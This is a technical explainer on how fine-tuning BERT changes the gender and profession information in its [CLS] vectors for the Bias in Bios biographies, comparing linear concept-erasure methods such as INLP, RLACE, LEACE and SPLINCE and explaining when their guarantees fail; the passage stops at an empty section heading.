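# How fine-tuning changes what BERT-style language models encode about gender and profession

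## Background: concepts as directions, fine-tuning, and the biographies dataset

BERT is a language model that turns a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that other software can use in place of the text. When the text is a professional biography, simple classifiers can usually recover the person's profession and gender from the vector. Users commonly fine-tune BERT, which means training it further on a task of their own, and this changes the vectors. A recruiter might want the vector to contain the profession but not the gender. Much of the research on whether the two can be separated uses BERT and one collection of about 400,000 biographies from the web.

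### From a biography to a vector

Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced the model in *BERT* (2018). BERT is an encoder, which turns text into vectors. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It also puts an extra token in front of every text, called [CLS] (short for "classification"), which doesn't stand for any word. Each token starts as a vector that depends only on the token and its place in the text. The base-sized model then applies twelve layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention adds to every token's vector some information from all the other tokens, both before and after it. The [CLS] vector, which has 768 numbers, starts out the same for every text, but by the last layer it depends on the whole text. In the biography studies, "representation" usually means this last-layer [CLS] vector.

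BERT is pretrained without human labels on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. It learns to predict hidden tokens and to judge whether one passage follows another. Only the second task uses the [CLS] vector directly. Devlin and colleagues note that this vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning, but that seems too strong for biographies. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) trained a linear classifier on [CLS] vectors from the unmodified model, and it picked the right profession out of 28 for 79% of the test biographies.

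### Frozen and fine-tuned models

That classifier sat on top of a frozen model. The experimenter runs each biography through BERT once and stores the resulting vector of 768 numbers. Training adjusts only a logistic regression, which has 768 weights and one constant for each profession, or 21,532 numbers in all. To classify a biography, the regression multiplies the vector by each profession's weights, adds up the products and the constant, and picks the profession with the highest total. Training doesn't change the vectors, so they keep whatever information about gender they already held.

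Fine-tuning puts the same linear layer on top of BERT but trains all of BERT's roughly 110 million weights along with it. The loss for each biography is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the true profession, and training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. Because BERT's own weights change, the same biography produces a different [CLS] vector after fine-tuning. Ravfogel and colleagues did this in 2022 for 30,000 batches of ten biographies, slightly more than one pass through their training data.

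The loss depends only on how well the model predicts profession. Training therefore tends to strengthen whatever information helps with that prediction, including gender where it helps, but the loss does not directly penalize the model for keeping the rest of the gender information. In both set-ups, the final decision is a linear function of the [CLS] vector, which is why much of the research looks at what linear methods can recover or delete from that vector.

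### Gender as a direction

Suppose each biography were represented by two numbers instead of 768, so that it could be plotted as a dot on graph paper. The women's dots cluster around a point two squares right of centre and the men's around a point two squares left, with both groups spread up and down the sheet. Gender then lies along the horizontal direction, because the horizontal coordinate is enough to predict it and the vertical one doesn't help. Suppose also that nurses' dots are high on the sheet and surgeons' dots are low, whatever their gender. Moving every dot sideways onto the vertical axis, which is called a projection, removes the information about gender and leaves the information about profession unchanged.

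In real biographies, however, most nurses are women and most surgeons are men, so the dots bunch at the top right and the bottom left. After the same sideways slide, a dot's height still predicts gender fairly well, because the high dots are mostly nurses. Removing the remaining gender information requires deleting a slanted direction instead, which also removes some of the profession information.

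The same arithmetic works with 768 numbers. A direction is a list of 768 weights, w, and a biography's position along it is the weighted sum w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈. If gender lies along w, this sum separates women's biographies from men's. A concept with 28 values, such as profession, generally needs several directions, which together span a subspace.

Different methods can produce different directions from the same data, so any "gender direction" is an estimate that depends on the method. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, compute the average position of each group and draw an arrow from one average to the other, so every dot affects the arrow. Another method is to train a classifier and use its weights as the direction. With a linear support vector machine, a common type of classifier, the dots on the outer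 edges of the two groups mainly determine the arrow, and dots deep inside a group may have no effect.

Binary gender in biographies fits the idea of concepts as directions well. *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer) compared a linear classifier with a small neural network on vectors from eleven families of language model. On the biographies, the linear classifier scored between 0.97 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect, and the neural network did no better. The paper averaged the vectors of all tokens instead of using [CLS]. Scores were much lower and more erratic on other datasets and for other sensitive attributes, so the result does not extend to ethnicity, for example.

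Gender is also easier to extract from some layers than from others. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) measured how easily a classifier could extract gender at each layer of several encoders, including BERT. The signal weakened through the early and middle layers and was strongest in the last layer, which feeds the profession classifier.

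### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on a model's representations, without changing the model, to test whether a concept can be recovered from them. For gender, the researcher trains the probe on [CLS] vectors with gender labels, then measures its accuracy on biographies not used to train the probe. A concept's decodability is the probe's accuracy on the whole vector.

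*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its weaknesses. An accuracy of, say, 87.8% can only be judged against a baseline, such as always guessing the most common label or training a probe on a randomised copy of the model. A flexible probe may also memorise its training data instead of picking up information in the vectors. Linear probes are less prone to this, which is one reason to use them. The more serious limitation is that the probe is trained separately from the model, so a gender probe with 99% accuracy shows that gender is recoverable from the vector but not that the profession classifier uses it. Belinkov cites experiments in which probes recovered a property that was of no use for the task the model was trained on.

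### Four measures of a concept subspace

*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) proposes four measures of where in a vector a concept is encoded, which accuracy on the whole vector does not show. With gender as the concept of interest and profession as the second concept, one first estimates the gender subspace, then splits every vector into the part inside that subspace and the part left after removing it. One then applies a gender probe and a profession probe to each part.

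Retention is the accuracy of the gender probe inside the gender subspace, and leakage is its accuracy on what remains after removing that subspace. A subspace contains gender well if retention is high and leakage is low. Purity is the error rate of the profession probe inside the gender subspace. High purity is good because it means the subspace carries little information about profession. Interference is the error rate of the profession probe after the removal. Low interference is good because it means that removing gender did little damage to the information about profession.

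Each measure ranges between the result on the full vector and the majority-class baseline, which is the score from always predicting the most common label. The percentages below are these two reference points, as Naowarat and colleagues report them for the gender subspace of pretrained BERT.

| Measure | Probe and input | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Gender accuracy inside the gender subspace | Full-vector accuracy, 99.1% | Majority-class accuracy, 53.5% |
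| Leakage | Gender accuracy after removal | Majority-class accuracy, 53.5% | Full-vector accuracy, 99.1% |
| Purity | Profession error inside the gender subspace | Majority-class error, 70.0% | Full-vector error, 25.3% |
| Interference | Profession error after removal | Full-vector error, 25.3% | Majority-class error, 70.0% |

A leakage score means little without the baseline and the full-vector result, which mark the ends of its range. For gender, a leakage of 60% is only about a seventh of the way from the baseline to full decodability, so the removal has mostly worked. For profession, where the range runs from 30.0% to 74.7%, the same 60% would mean that two thirds of the recoverable information was still there. If a model barely encodes a concept in the first place, leakage is low whichever subspace is removed, because there was little to remove. Naowarat and colleagues warn against comparing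 raw scores between models for this reason, which is relevant to any comparison of BERT before and after fine-tuning. The full-vector result is not a strict ceiling, because a probe on a few well-chosen directions sometimes generalises slightly better than one on all 768 numbers.

Retention and leakage are both needed because a vector can hold the same information in more than one direction. On pretrained BERT, logistic regression found a gender direction with 99.3% retention. With that direction removed, a new probe still recovered gender with 98.7% accuracy. Measuring retention alone would have missed the gender information outside that direction.

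Purity and interference are also not symmetrical between two concepts. A gender subspace has one dimension, which is too few to separate 28 professions, so its purity is nearly always high. A profession subspace has many dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for gender to overlap with it. Good scores for the gender subspace therefore do not guarantee good scores for the profession subspace.

### The biographies

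In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built the dataset to study gender bias in recruiting software. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for English lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, merged some variants (such as "economics professor" into "professor") and dropped duplicates. This left 397,340 biographies with a median length of 72 tokens. The task is to predict the occupation from the biography without its opening sentence, which states the occupation. Gender labels come from the pronouns, since third-person English biographies nearly always contain "she" or "he".

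Later studies use slightly fewer biographies because some had disappeared from the web. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) uses 393,423, split into 255,710 for training, 39,369 for development and 98,344 for testing. This is now the usual split. The majority-class baselines on the test set are 53.5% for gender and 30.0% for profession, where the most common class is professor.

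Results from different papers are not always directly comparable, even when the papers use the same split. For pretrained BERT without fine-tuning, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) report a profession accuracy of 80.9%, while Naowarat and colleagues report 74.7%. Much of the difference is probably because Naowarat and colleagues trained their probes on the development set, which is less than a sixth the size of the training set. They used the training set to estimate subspaces, and kept the two sets apart to test whether a subspace still works on biographies not used to estimate it.

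The gender labels come from the pronouns, and in the 2020 experiments BERT received text that still contained the pronouns and names, so a gender probe's 99% accuracy is not very surprising. Deleting those words is not enough to hide gender, though. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr", drew a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, and could still predict gender with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the remaining signal came from words such as "husband", "mother" and "women".

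The dataset's creators acknowledge that its two gender labels erase people who fit neither, and that they could not be sure the subjects wrote their own biographies. People with online biographies are not representative of the workforce, and all the texts are in English. Schröder and colleagues complain that too many fairness studies test only binary gender. The complaint is reasonable, since gender in these biographies is about the easiest case for a removal method.

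### The gap in true positive rates

Probes test the vectors. To test the decisions, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared how often a classifier recognises women and men who really are in a given profession. The true positive rate, or TPR, for women in profession y is the share of women with that profession whom the classifier correctly assigns to it:

TPR(women, y) = P(predicted profession = y | woman, true profession = y)

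The TPR gap for the profession is TPR(women, y) − TPR(men, y). A negative gap means the classifier misses women more often than men. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, which flips the sign.

In an invented example, a test set contains 1,000 architects, 250 women and 750 men. The classifier labels 150 of the women and 540 of the men as architects. The rates are 150/250 = 0.60 for women and 540/750 = 0.72 for men, so the gap is −0.12. Women make up 25% of the architects in the test set but only about 22% (150 of 690) of those the classifier identifies. A recruiter who searched with this tool would therefore see a smaller share of women than the profession actually has.

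De-Arteaga and colleagues measured this effect with a simple classifier that used only which words occur in a biography. It correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified.

With 28 professions there are 28 gaps, and two summary numbers are in common use. The first is the root mean square:

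RMS gap = √[(gap₁² + gap₂² + … + gap₂₈²) / 28]

Squaring keeps positive and negative gaps from cancelling. If two more invented professions, with gaps of +0.10 and +0.02, are added to the architects, the plain average of the three gaps is zero, which would suggest a fair classifier, while the root mean square is 0.09. One drawback is that every profession counts equally. Rappers, with 1,406 biographies in the original dataset, count as much as professors, with 118,400, even though a gap based on a few hundred test cases is noisy.

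The second summary is the correlation, across professions, between the TPR gap and the share of women. If women make up 25%, 80% and 55% of the three invented professions, the correlation is about 0.99, so the classifier does best on women in professions where women are common. In the real data, De-Arteaga and colleagues found correlations of 0.82 to 0.86 for three kinds of classifier, and 0.71 to 0.74 after deleting names and pronouns. Halving every gap would halve the root mean square but leave the correlation unchanged.

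### Before, during or after

Fine-tuning BERT raised profession accuracy from 79% to 85% in the 2022 experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues, so someone who wants an accurate profession classifier that does not use gender will probably fine-tune it. They can remove gender before, during or after fine-tuning. Removing it before means altering the pretrained model, and training on profession labels may then bring gender back. Removing it during fine-tuning lets the weights adapt to the removal as they change. Removing it afterward means deleting the gender directions from the fine-tuned model's [CLS] vectors and refitting only the last layer. This takes little compute, but it has to work with however fine-tuning has arranged gender and profession in those vectors.

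## What a projection guarantees in theory, and when the guarantee lapses

A projection hides gender from linear classifiers if it gives women and men the same average representation. Several methods can meet this condition exactly on a fixed set of vectors. But the guarantee can fail on new biographies, with a classifier that chooses among many professions, or when someone trains the model further after fitting the projection.

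### The zero-covariance condition

Let x be a representation of 768 numbers and let z be the gender label, +1 for women and −1 for men. A linear predictor of gender computes a score w·x + k from weights w and a constant k. Linear guardedness means that no such predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss (including the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression). Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved in *LEACE* that this holds exactly when every coordinate of x has zero covariance with z.

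Write c for Cov(x, z), a list of 768 covariances, one for each coordinate. If a share p of the biographies are about women, and the average representations of women and men are μ₊ and μ₋, then

c = 2p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋)

So c points from the men's average towards the women's average, and it is zero exactly when the two averages coincide.

The first half of the proof assumes that the averages for women and men are equal. Any linear score then also has the same average in both groups. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over a group is at least as large as the loss at the group's average score (Jensen's inequality). A constant guess that gives everyone the shared average score therefore does at least as well as any linear predictor.

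Now suppose that the averages differ. At the best constant guess, where all the weights are zero, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to −c. Moving the weights slightly in the direction of c therefore lowers the loss, so the constant guess was not the best available.

A projection replaces x with Px, where P is a matrix. Because covariance is linear, Cov(Px, z) = P Cov(x, z) = Pc. Linear guardedness therefore holds after the projection if and only if Pc = 0, meaning that c lies in the kernel of P, the set of directions P maps to zero. P may remove other directions too, but it doesn't have to.

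Removing one direction is therefore enough for gender. Profession has 28 values, so c becomes a table with one column per profession. The 28 indicators always add up to one, so these columns span at most 27 directions, and the projection has to remove the whole span.

After the projection, every linear score has the same average for women and men, including the scores that a profession classifier computes for "nurse" or "surgeon". The classifier's final choices can still differ by gender, because picking the highest of 28 scores isn't a linear operation.

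### Deleting a probe's own direction

It seems natural to find gender by training a probe and then to delete the direction given by the probe's weights. A constructed example with two coordinates shows why this can fail. Let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let n be standard normal noise, and let

x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n

The second coordinate carries no information about gender, but it equals the noise in the first. A probe can therefore compute x₁ − x₂ = z and predict gender perfectly. Deleting the probe's direction, (1, −1), leaves the sum x₁ + x₂ = z + 2n. The sign of this sum still matches the sign of z about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

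The covariance of z with x₁ is 1 and with x₂ is 0, so c = (1, 0). Deleting that direction leaves only x₂, which is pure noise, and accuracy drops to 50%. The probe has a weight on x₂ because x₂ cancels noise in x₁, so the probe's direction reflects both where gender is encoded and a correction for everything else. For a probe fitted by least squares, the weights are S⁻¹c, where S is the covariance matrix of x. They point along c only in special cases, such as when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

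Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method that Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2020, deals with the leftover gender information by repetition. It trains a linear classifier for gender with weights w₁ and applies the projection

P₁ = I − w₁w₁ᵀ / ‖w₁‖²

which deletes the direction w₁ and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. It then trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, deletes that direction too, and continues until a new classifier does little better than always guessing the majority. The final projection is the product of all the steps. The paper acknowledges that one step is usually not enough.

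In the constructed example, the second step of INLP deletes (1, 1) and leaves nothing. This removes gender, but it also removes n, which might have been useful for predicting profession. With 768 coordinates, each step does less damage, but INLP may need many steps. Each step multiplies the length of c, the gap between the averages, by the sine of the angle between c and the deleted direction. If the two are nearly perpendicular, as they can be when the probe relies heavily on noise correction, c hardly changes.

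In the 2022 experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues, a gender probe on pretrained BERT's frozen [CLS] vectors scored 99.8%, and a new probe still scored 99.3% after one INLP step. Fifty steps lowered gender accuracy to 52.0%, slightly below the majority baseline of 53.5%, but also lowered profession accuracy from 79.9% to 71.3%. Removing a different single direction, which they found by another method, lowered gender accuracy to 52.2% and profession accuracy only to 79.2%.

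The discrepancy surprised Shauli Ravfogel, who devised both methods. Ravfogel has explained that the second method came out of an attempt to prove INLP optimal, which failed because INLP is not optimal for classification. Removing the subspace that encodes a concept most clearly does not, in general, hide the concept. Ravfogel also points out that INLP needs many directions even on its own training data, so poor generalisation can't explain the discrepancy.

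The 2022 paper shows that, for linear regression, the best single direction to delete is the covariance direction. The first step of INLP instead deletes the direction of the regression weights, which is generally different. For partial least squares, which finds the direction of greatest covariance, the two directions are the same and INLP is optimal.

### Mean projection and RLACE

Mean projection, the method of Haghighatkhah and colleagues, follows almost directly from the zero-covariance condition. It computes the two group averages, takes their difference w = μ₊ − μ₋, and applies P = I − wwᵀ / ‖w‖² once. Since w is parallel to c, Pc = 0. Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed the method on geometric and empirical grounds, and Belrose and colleagues later proved that it achieves linear guardedness. On GloVe vectors, which represent each word by one fixed list of numbers, a single mean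 projection achieved what took INLP 10 to 15 steps. A concept with k classes needs k − 1 projections.

RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) is the 2022 method that found the single direction in BERT. It treats removal as a game between two players. One chooses a projection that deletes a fixed number of directions, and the other then trains the best gender classifier it can on the projected vectors. The first player wants the classifier's loss to be as high as possible:

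max over P, min over w, of the average loss of w·Px

Finding the exact solution is intractable in general, partly because the set of projections of a given size is not convex. A weighted average of two such projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore widens the search to all weighted averages of these projections, a set called the Fantope. It alternates between small steps that improve the classifier and small steps that change P to make the classifier worse. After each round, it moves P back to the nearest point in the Fantope.

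Ravfogel and colleagues say that this procedure isn't guaranteed to converge, though it worked well in their experiments. They also corrected an earlier version of the paper, which had wrongly claimed that the game is convex–concave and that the order of the players therefore doesn't matter. The order does matter, and the projection has to come first. If the classifier uses squared loss instead of logistic loss, the game has an exact solution, which is to delete c. RLACE with one direction is then the same as mean projection.

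### LEACE

Mean projection meets the condition, but it can change the vectors more than necessary. The condition specifies which direction P must delete, but not where each point should land. Mean projection moves each point onto the hyperplane perpendicular to c, while LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) minimizes the average squared distance between x and its replacement.

It does this in three steps, after subtracting the overall average from every vector. First it multiplies each vector by W = S^(−1/2), a transformation called whitening, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives every direction a variance of one. It then deletes the direction Wc with an ordinary perpendicular projection. Finally it undoes the whitening and adds the average back. For centred vectors the whole operation is

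P = I − W⁻¹QW

where Q is the perpendicular projection onto the direction Wc. (If some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse.)

For a two-valued concept such as gender, the formula reduces to something simpler. With probe weights w = S⁻¹c,

Px = x − c (w·x) / (w·c)

LEACE uses the probe's weights to estimate how much gender signal a vector contains and subtracts that amount along the covariance direction. In the constructed example, w = (1, −1) and c = (1, 0), so LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, x₂), which is (n, n). LEACE replaces the first coordinate with the best estimate available from the remaining information, whereas mean projection sets it to zero.

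The table compares the methods on the constructed example. The last column gives the average squared distance that the points move.

| Method | What remains of (x₁, x₂) | Gender accuracy | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the probe's direction once | (z/2 + n, z/2 + n) | 69% | 0.5 |
| INLP, two steps | (0, 0) | 50% | 3 |
| Mean projection, or RLACE with one direction | (0, n) | 50% | 2 |
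| LEACE | (n, n) | 50% | 1 |

Belrose and colleagues proved that LEACE makes the smallest change of any linear method that achieves guardedness, under any squared distance that comes from an inner product. LEACE needs gender labels only for fitting. On the BERT biographies it took about a hundredth of the time RLACE did, because it requires only averages and covariances. However, its projections can lengthen a vector, which perpendicular projections cannot do. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of some large models, the vectors grew until the computation broke down, and the researchers had to blend in a perpendicular projection to prevent this.

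### Preserving the covariance with profession

A small average change is not necessarily a harmless one, because LEACE takes no account of profession. If the profession signal overlaps with c, LEACE removes the overlapping part. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second requirement. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in the preprint), deletes c while keeping the covariance between the representation and the task label exactly as it was. With y for profession, the two conditions are

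P Cov(x, z) = 0 and P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

Both conditions can hold as long as the gender and profession covariances don't share a direction. If they did, P would have to delete and preserve the same direction. Among the projections that satisfy both conditions, SPLINCE picks the one that changes the vectors least. Like LEACE, it whitens the data, projects it and then undoes the whitening, but its projection is oblique rather than orthogonal.

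Another constructed example shows how LEACE and SPLINCE differ. Suppose that, in whitened coordinates, gender covariance points along (1, 0) and profession covariance is (0.6, 0.8). LEACE turns a point (u, v) into (0, v), which reduces gender covariance to zero and shrinks profession covariance to (0, 0.8). SPLINCE turns the same point into (0.75v, v), which also reduces gender covariance to zero but keeps profession covariance at (0.6, 0.8).

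Both outputs contain only v, so SPLINCE retains no more information about u than the other projection, even though its result looks better. Holstege and colleagues' other theorem generalises this. If two projections have the same kernel, a linear layer refitted without regularisation makes identical predictions from either output.

A projection maps two vectors to the same point exactly when their difference lies in its kernel. Two projections with the same kernel therefore merge the same vectors, and an invertible linear map converts the output of one into the output of the other. Linear layers can compute the same set of scores from either output, so the lowest achievable loss and the predictions that achieve it are also the same.

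When the concept is gender, mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all have the same kernel, the single direction c. The choice between them makes no difference to someone who projects the [CLS] vectors and then fits a new profession layer to convergence with no penalty on the weights. INLP normally removes more directions, so the theorem doesn't imply that it is equivalent to the other three.

The choice of method can matter if the layer is regularised, meaning that training penalises large weights. In the example, (0.75v, v) is a stretched copy of (0, v), so a layer can produce the same score with weights that are 20% smaller, which lowers the penalty. The choice can also matter if one keeps the old profession layer instead of refitting it. Measured differences between the three methods on a fine-tuned model should therefore come from how the last layer was trained, not from one method keeping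 information that another destroyed.

### What happens when the weights change

The condition Pc = 0 refers to the covariance c of one set of vectors. Fine-tuning BERT after fitting P on the pretrained model gives the same biographies new vectors with a new covariance c′, and the theory doesn't guarantee that Pc′ = 0.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and the averages for women and men are 4 apart. The best linear classifier puts its boundary halfway between them, 2 standard deviations from each, and is right 97.7% of the time. Projecting out the line between the averages reduces its accuracy to chance. Now suppose fine-tuning turns that line by 30 degrees and changes nothing else. The old projection removes only the part of the gap that lies along the old line, leaving a gap of 4 × sin 30° = 2. A new classifier trained on the projected vectors is right 84%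 of the time. Refitting the projection to the fine-tuned model's vectors brings accuracy back to chance.

Even a 10-degree turn would leave a gap of 0.7 and an accuracy of about 64%. The gap could also grow during fine-tuning, and the same turn would then leave more gender signal.

Keeping the old projection as a fixed layer on top of BERT during fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem. The profession loss then depends only on Px, so its gradient doesn't push BERT to change what it encodes in the deleted direction. But training can still strengthen gender information in the remaining directions, because nothing in the loss keeps c′ in the kernel.

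Belrose and colleagues faced a related problem within a single model. They wanted to remove a concept at every layer, but removing it at one layer changes the input to all later layers, so projections fitted separately on the unmodified model might fail when applied together. Their solution, concept scrubbing, fits and applies a projection at the first layer, recomputes the second layer's vectors, fits a projection to those, and so on. They suggest using it during fine-tuning too, but say it is unclear whether training would then lead the model to encode the concept nonlinearly instead.

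Changes above the projection are harmless to the guarantee, because retraining only the profession layer doesn't alter x or c.

### New biographies, and accuracy instead of loss

Even with fixed weights, the guarantee covers only the biographies used to fit the projection. The averages of women and men in a sample differ slightly from those in the wider population, so deleting the sample's c leaves a small gap between the two groups' averages on new data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the concept is strongly encoded, the squared size of this gap (in whitened coordinates) is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of coordinates and n the number of fitting examples. With 768 coordinates and the 255,710 training biographies, d/n is 0.003. With 5,000 biographies, it would be about fifty times larger.

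That suggests the sampling error is a minor problem for gender in the full biographies dataset, and Naowarat and colleagues found that LEACE's leakage was close to its best possible value on biographies from that dataset that it had not been fitted to. It leaked more on speech recordings of unseen speakers. They also caution that many earlier studies used the same data to fit the projection and to train the probe. LEACE has zero leakage in that set-up by construction, so a probe at chance would show only that the projection was implemented correctly.

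Linear guardedness also concerns average loss rather than accuracy, and a well-placed cut-off can separate two groups even when their averages are equal. Suppose, in another constructed case, that every man has a score of 0, while nine women in ten have a score of 1 and the tenth has −9. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression makes the same guess for everyone. But if there are equal numbers of women and men, a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 95% of people correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues mention this weakness of mean projection, which arises because a few outliers can pull the average away from where most of the points are. They propose using a version of the median, which is more robust but takes a lot of computation in hundreds of dimensions.

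### Many professions and log-linear guardedness

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that if a linear classifier can't predict gender from the vectors, a linear classifier for two professions can't pass gender on through its predictions, but one for more than two professions sometimes can. Much of the early work on concept removal assumed that no linear profession classifier could.

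A log-linear model is a logistic regression, or its multiclass version, which turns linear scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Log-linear guardedness means that such a model can use the vectors to reduce its cross-entropy loss for predicting gender by less than a small amount ε, compared with ignoring them. This is similar to linear guardedness, but it uses one specific loss and allows a tolerance of ε.

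With two professions, the predicted label depends on which side of one boundary x falls, so guessing gender from the label amounts to using that boundary to guess gender from x. The label therefore can't reveal much about gender, because the boundary would then be a better linear gender classifier than guardedness allows. The formal proof uses a simplified family of models that can output only two different probabilities.

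The argument fails with four labels. Suppose one group of women is at (1, 1) and another at (−1, −1), while two groups of men are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and all four groups are the same size. The women's average and the men's average are both (0, 0), so linear guardedness holds exactly. But a log-linear classifier with one class for each corner can still identify the corner, and therefore the gender, by giving each corner its own weight vector and picking the highest score. Each score has the same average for women and men, but picking the highest one combines several linear boundaries, which together can separate groups that no single boundary can.

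Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on frozen BERT vectors of biographies after removing gender with RLACE. For 15 pairs of professions, the predictions of ordinary two-way profession classifiers revealed very little about gender. The researchers then trained classifiers with more output labels to reveal gender, and four to eight labels were enough to recover nearly all the gender information.

Those leaking classifiers were not predicting professions, so the experiment shows that leakage is possible but not whether a normal 28-way profession classifier leaks, a distinction the paper also makes. Still, a recruiter can't treat a gender probe at chance on the [CLS] vectors as proof that the predicted professions are independent of gender. They could hardly be independent if the classifier is accurate, since a correct prediction of "nurse" already suggests that the person is a woman.

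The guarantee does not cover nonlinear models that use the vectors. A small neural network could solve the four-corner example directly. In the RLACE paper's GloVe experiments, nonlinear classifiers still predicted gender with over 90% accuracy after the projection had reduced the accuracy of linear classifiers to near chance.

### Probes that pick up the task

Gender information can survive a projection, as discussed above. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, are equally concerned that a projection built from a probe may delete information about profession or mix gender into it.

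Their central result assumes conditions that should favour the probe: gender and profession occupy separate coordinates, and the gender coordinates alone predict gender perfectly. A probe that maximises its margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest points) will still put weight on the profession coordinates if they help with the hardest cases. Logistic regression tends towards the same solution on separable data if trained for long enough.

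Four constructed biographies show how this works. Let the first coordinate be gender and the second profession, with a female nurse at (1, 1), a female surgeon at (3, −1), a male surgeon at (−1, −1) and a male nurse at (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first coordinate predicts gender perfectly with a margin of 1. A probe along the diagonal (1, 1) is also perfect but has a margin of 1.41, so training selects it. INLP then deletes the diagonal, which moves both the female nurse and the male surgeon to (0, 0). Before the projection, a classifier that used only the second coordinate predicted profession perfectly and ignored gender. Afterward, it gives the female nurse and the male surgeon the same score, and it gives the male nurse a higher nurse score than the female nurse.

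Kumar and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this mixing or damage occurs in the first INLP step and later steps can't undo it. Each further step generally shortens the vectors, so enough steps will destroy all the information in them. The paper makes a similar argument about adversarial training, which trains a model so that a gender classifier on top of it fails. The classifier can do just as badly on a representation that still depends on gender as on a clean one, and the representation that depends on gender can have a larger margin on the main task.

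One study tested INLP on classifiers trained not to use the unwanted concept. A good removal method should have left these classifiers unchanged. The data were sentence pairs, two sets of tweets and a synthetic dataset. INLP reduced the sentence-pair classifier to random guessing whenever the concept and the task label were correlated, and it lowered the accuracy of both tweet classifiers to below 60%. Stopping INLP early didn't reliably help. On the synthetic data, when task performance began to drop, changing the concept in the text shifted the classifier's output by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP began.

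These experiments put INLP at a disadvantage because the main results keep the task classifier fixed while its input vectors change, and a refitted classifier could use whatever information remains. The datasets also don't include the biographies. But the proposed sanity check, that removing a concept should not make a clean classifier start using it, is sensible for any method. The paper also proposes a "spuriousness score", which compares a classifier's accuracy on cases that go against the correlation, such as male nurses, with a clean classifier's accuracy on the same cases. If those figures were 60% and 80%, the score would be 1 − 60/80 = 0.25.

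Ravfogel accepts in reply that INLP and RLACE work with correlations rather than causes, and that one can construct cases where they find the wrong subspace, but maintains that they are effective in practice. Belrose and colleagues cite the critique as a reason to prefer LEACE, which deletes one direction for gender, while INLP deletes dozens. *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses the shrinking problem differently, using the gradients of a nonlinear probe to decide how to move each vector, so that repeated steps don't reduce the number of dimensions.

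Methods based on averages avoid the margin problem, but correlation between gender and profession still affects them. If the four constructed biographies are equally common, the difference between the women's and men's averages is (4, 0), and deleting it doesn't change the profession coordinate. If 90% of the women are nurses and 90% of the men are surgeons, the averages move to (1.2, 0.8) and (−1.2, −0.8), and the covariance direction is also slanted. Mean projection then changes the profession coordinate from 1 to 0.23 for the female nurse and from 1 to 2.08 for the male nurse.

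### Gender within a profession

He and colleagues prove that no projection can avoid this kind of distortion. Suppose a dataset contains only nurses and surgeons, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. Suppose also that a linear score is on average one point higher for nurses than for surgeons of the same gender. If the score had no other link to gender, the women's overall average would be 0.6 points higher than the men's because more of the women are nurses. Linear guardedness requires women and men to have equal overall averages, so within each profession, men must score 0.6 points higher than women on average. Gender is then again linearly related to the score among nurses alone.

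There are only two other ways to balance the averages. One is to let the gap between nurses and surgeons differ by gender, which also creates a difference between women and men within at least one profession. The other is to give up the linear profession signal. SPLINCE is designed to preserve that signal, so it must leave a gender difference within at least one profession whenever gender and profession are correlated.

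The paper's measurements come from images, not biographies. In one set of hospital chest X-rays, 88% of patients with a chest tube had a collapsed lung, against about 11% of the others. After LEACE was used to remove information about the tube from the vectors, predicting the tube from them across all patients worked less well than guessing from the diagnosis alone. The removal had therefore succeeded by the usual test, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The same kind of leakage remained in all four models that He and colleagues tested on photographs of faces.

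A proposed variant, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages within each class of the task label instead of across the whole dataset. For biographies, that would mean giving female and male nurses the same average representation, and likewise female and male surgeons. A gender probe on the full dataset would then score above chance, because profession predicts gender. Which version is preferable depends on whether the goal is to hide gender from anyone who sees the vectors or to have the classifier treat women and men in the same profession alike, as measured by the TPR gap.

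## Measuring the same model before and after fine-tuning

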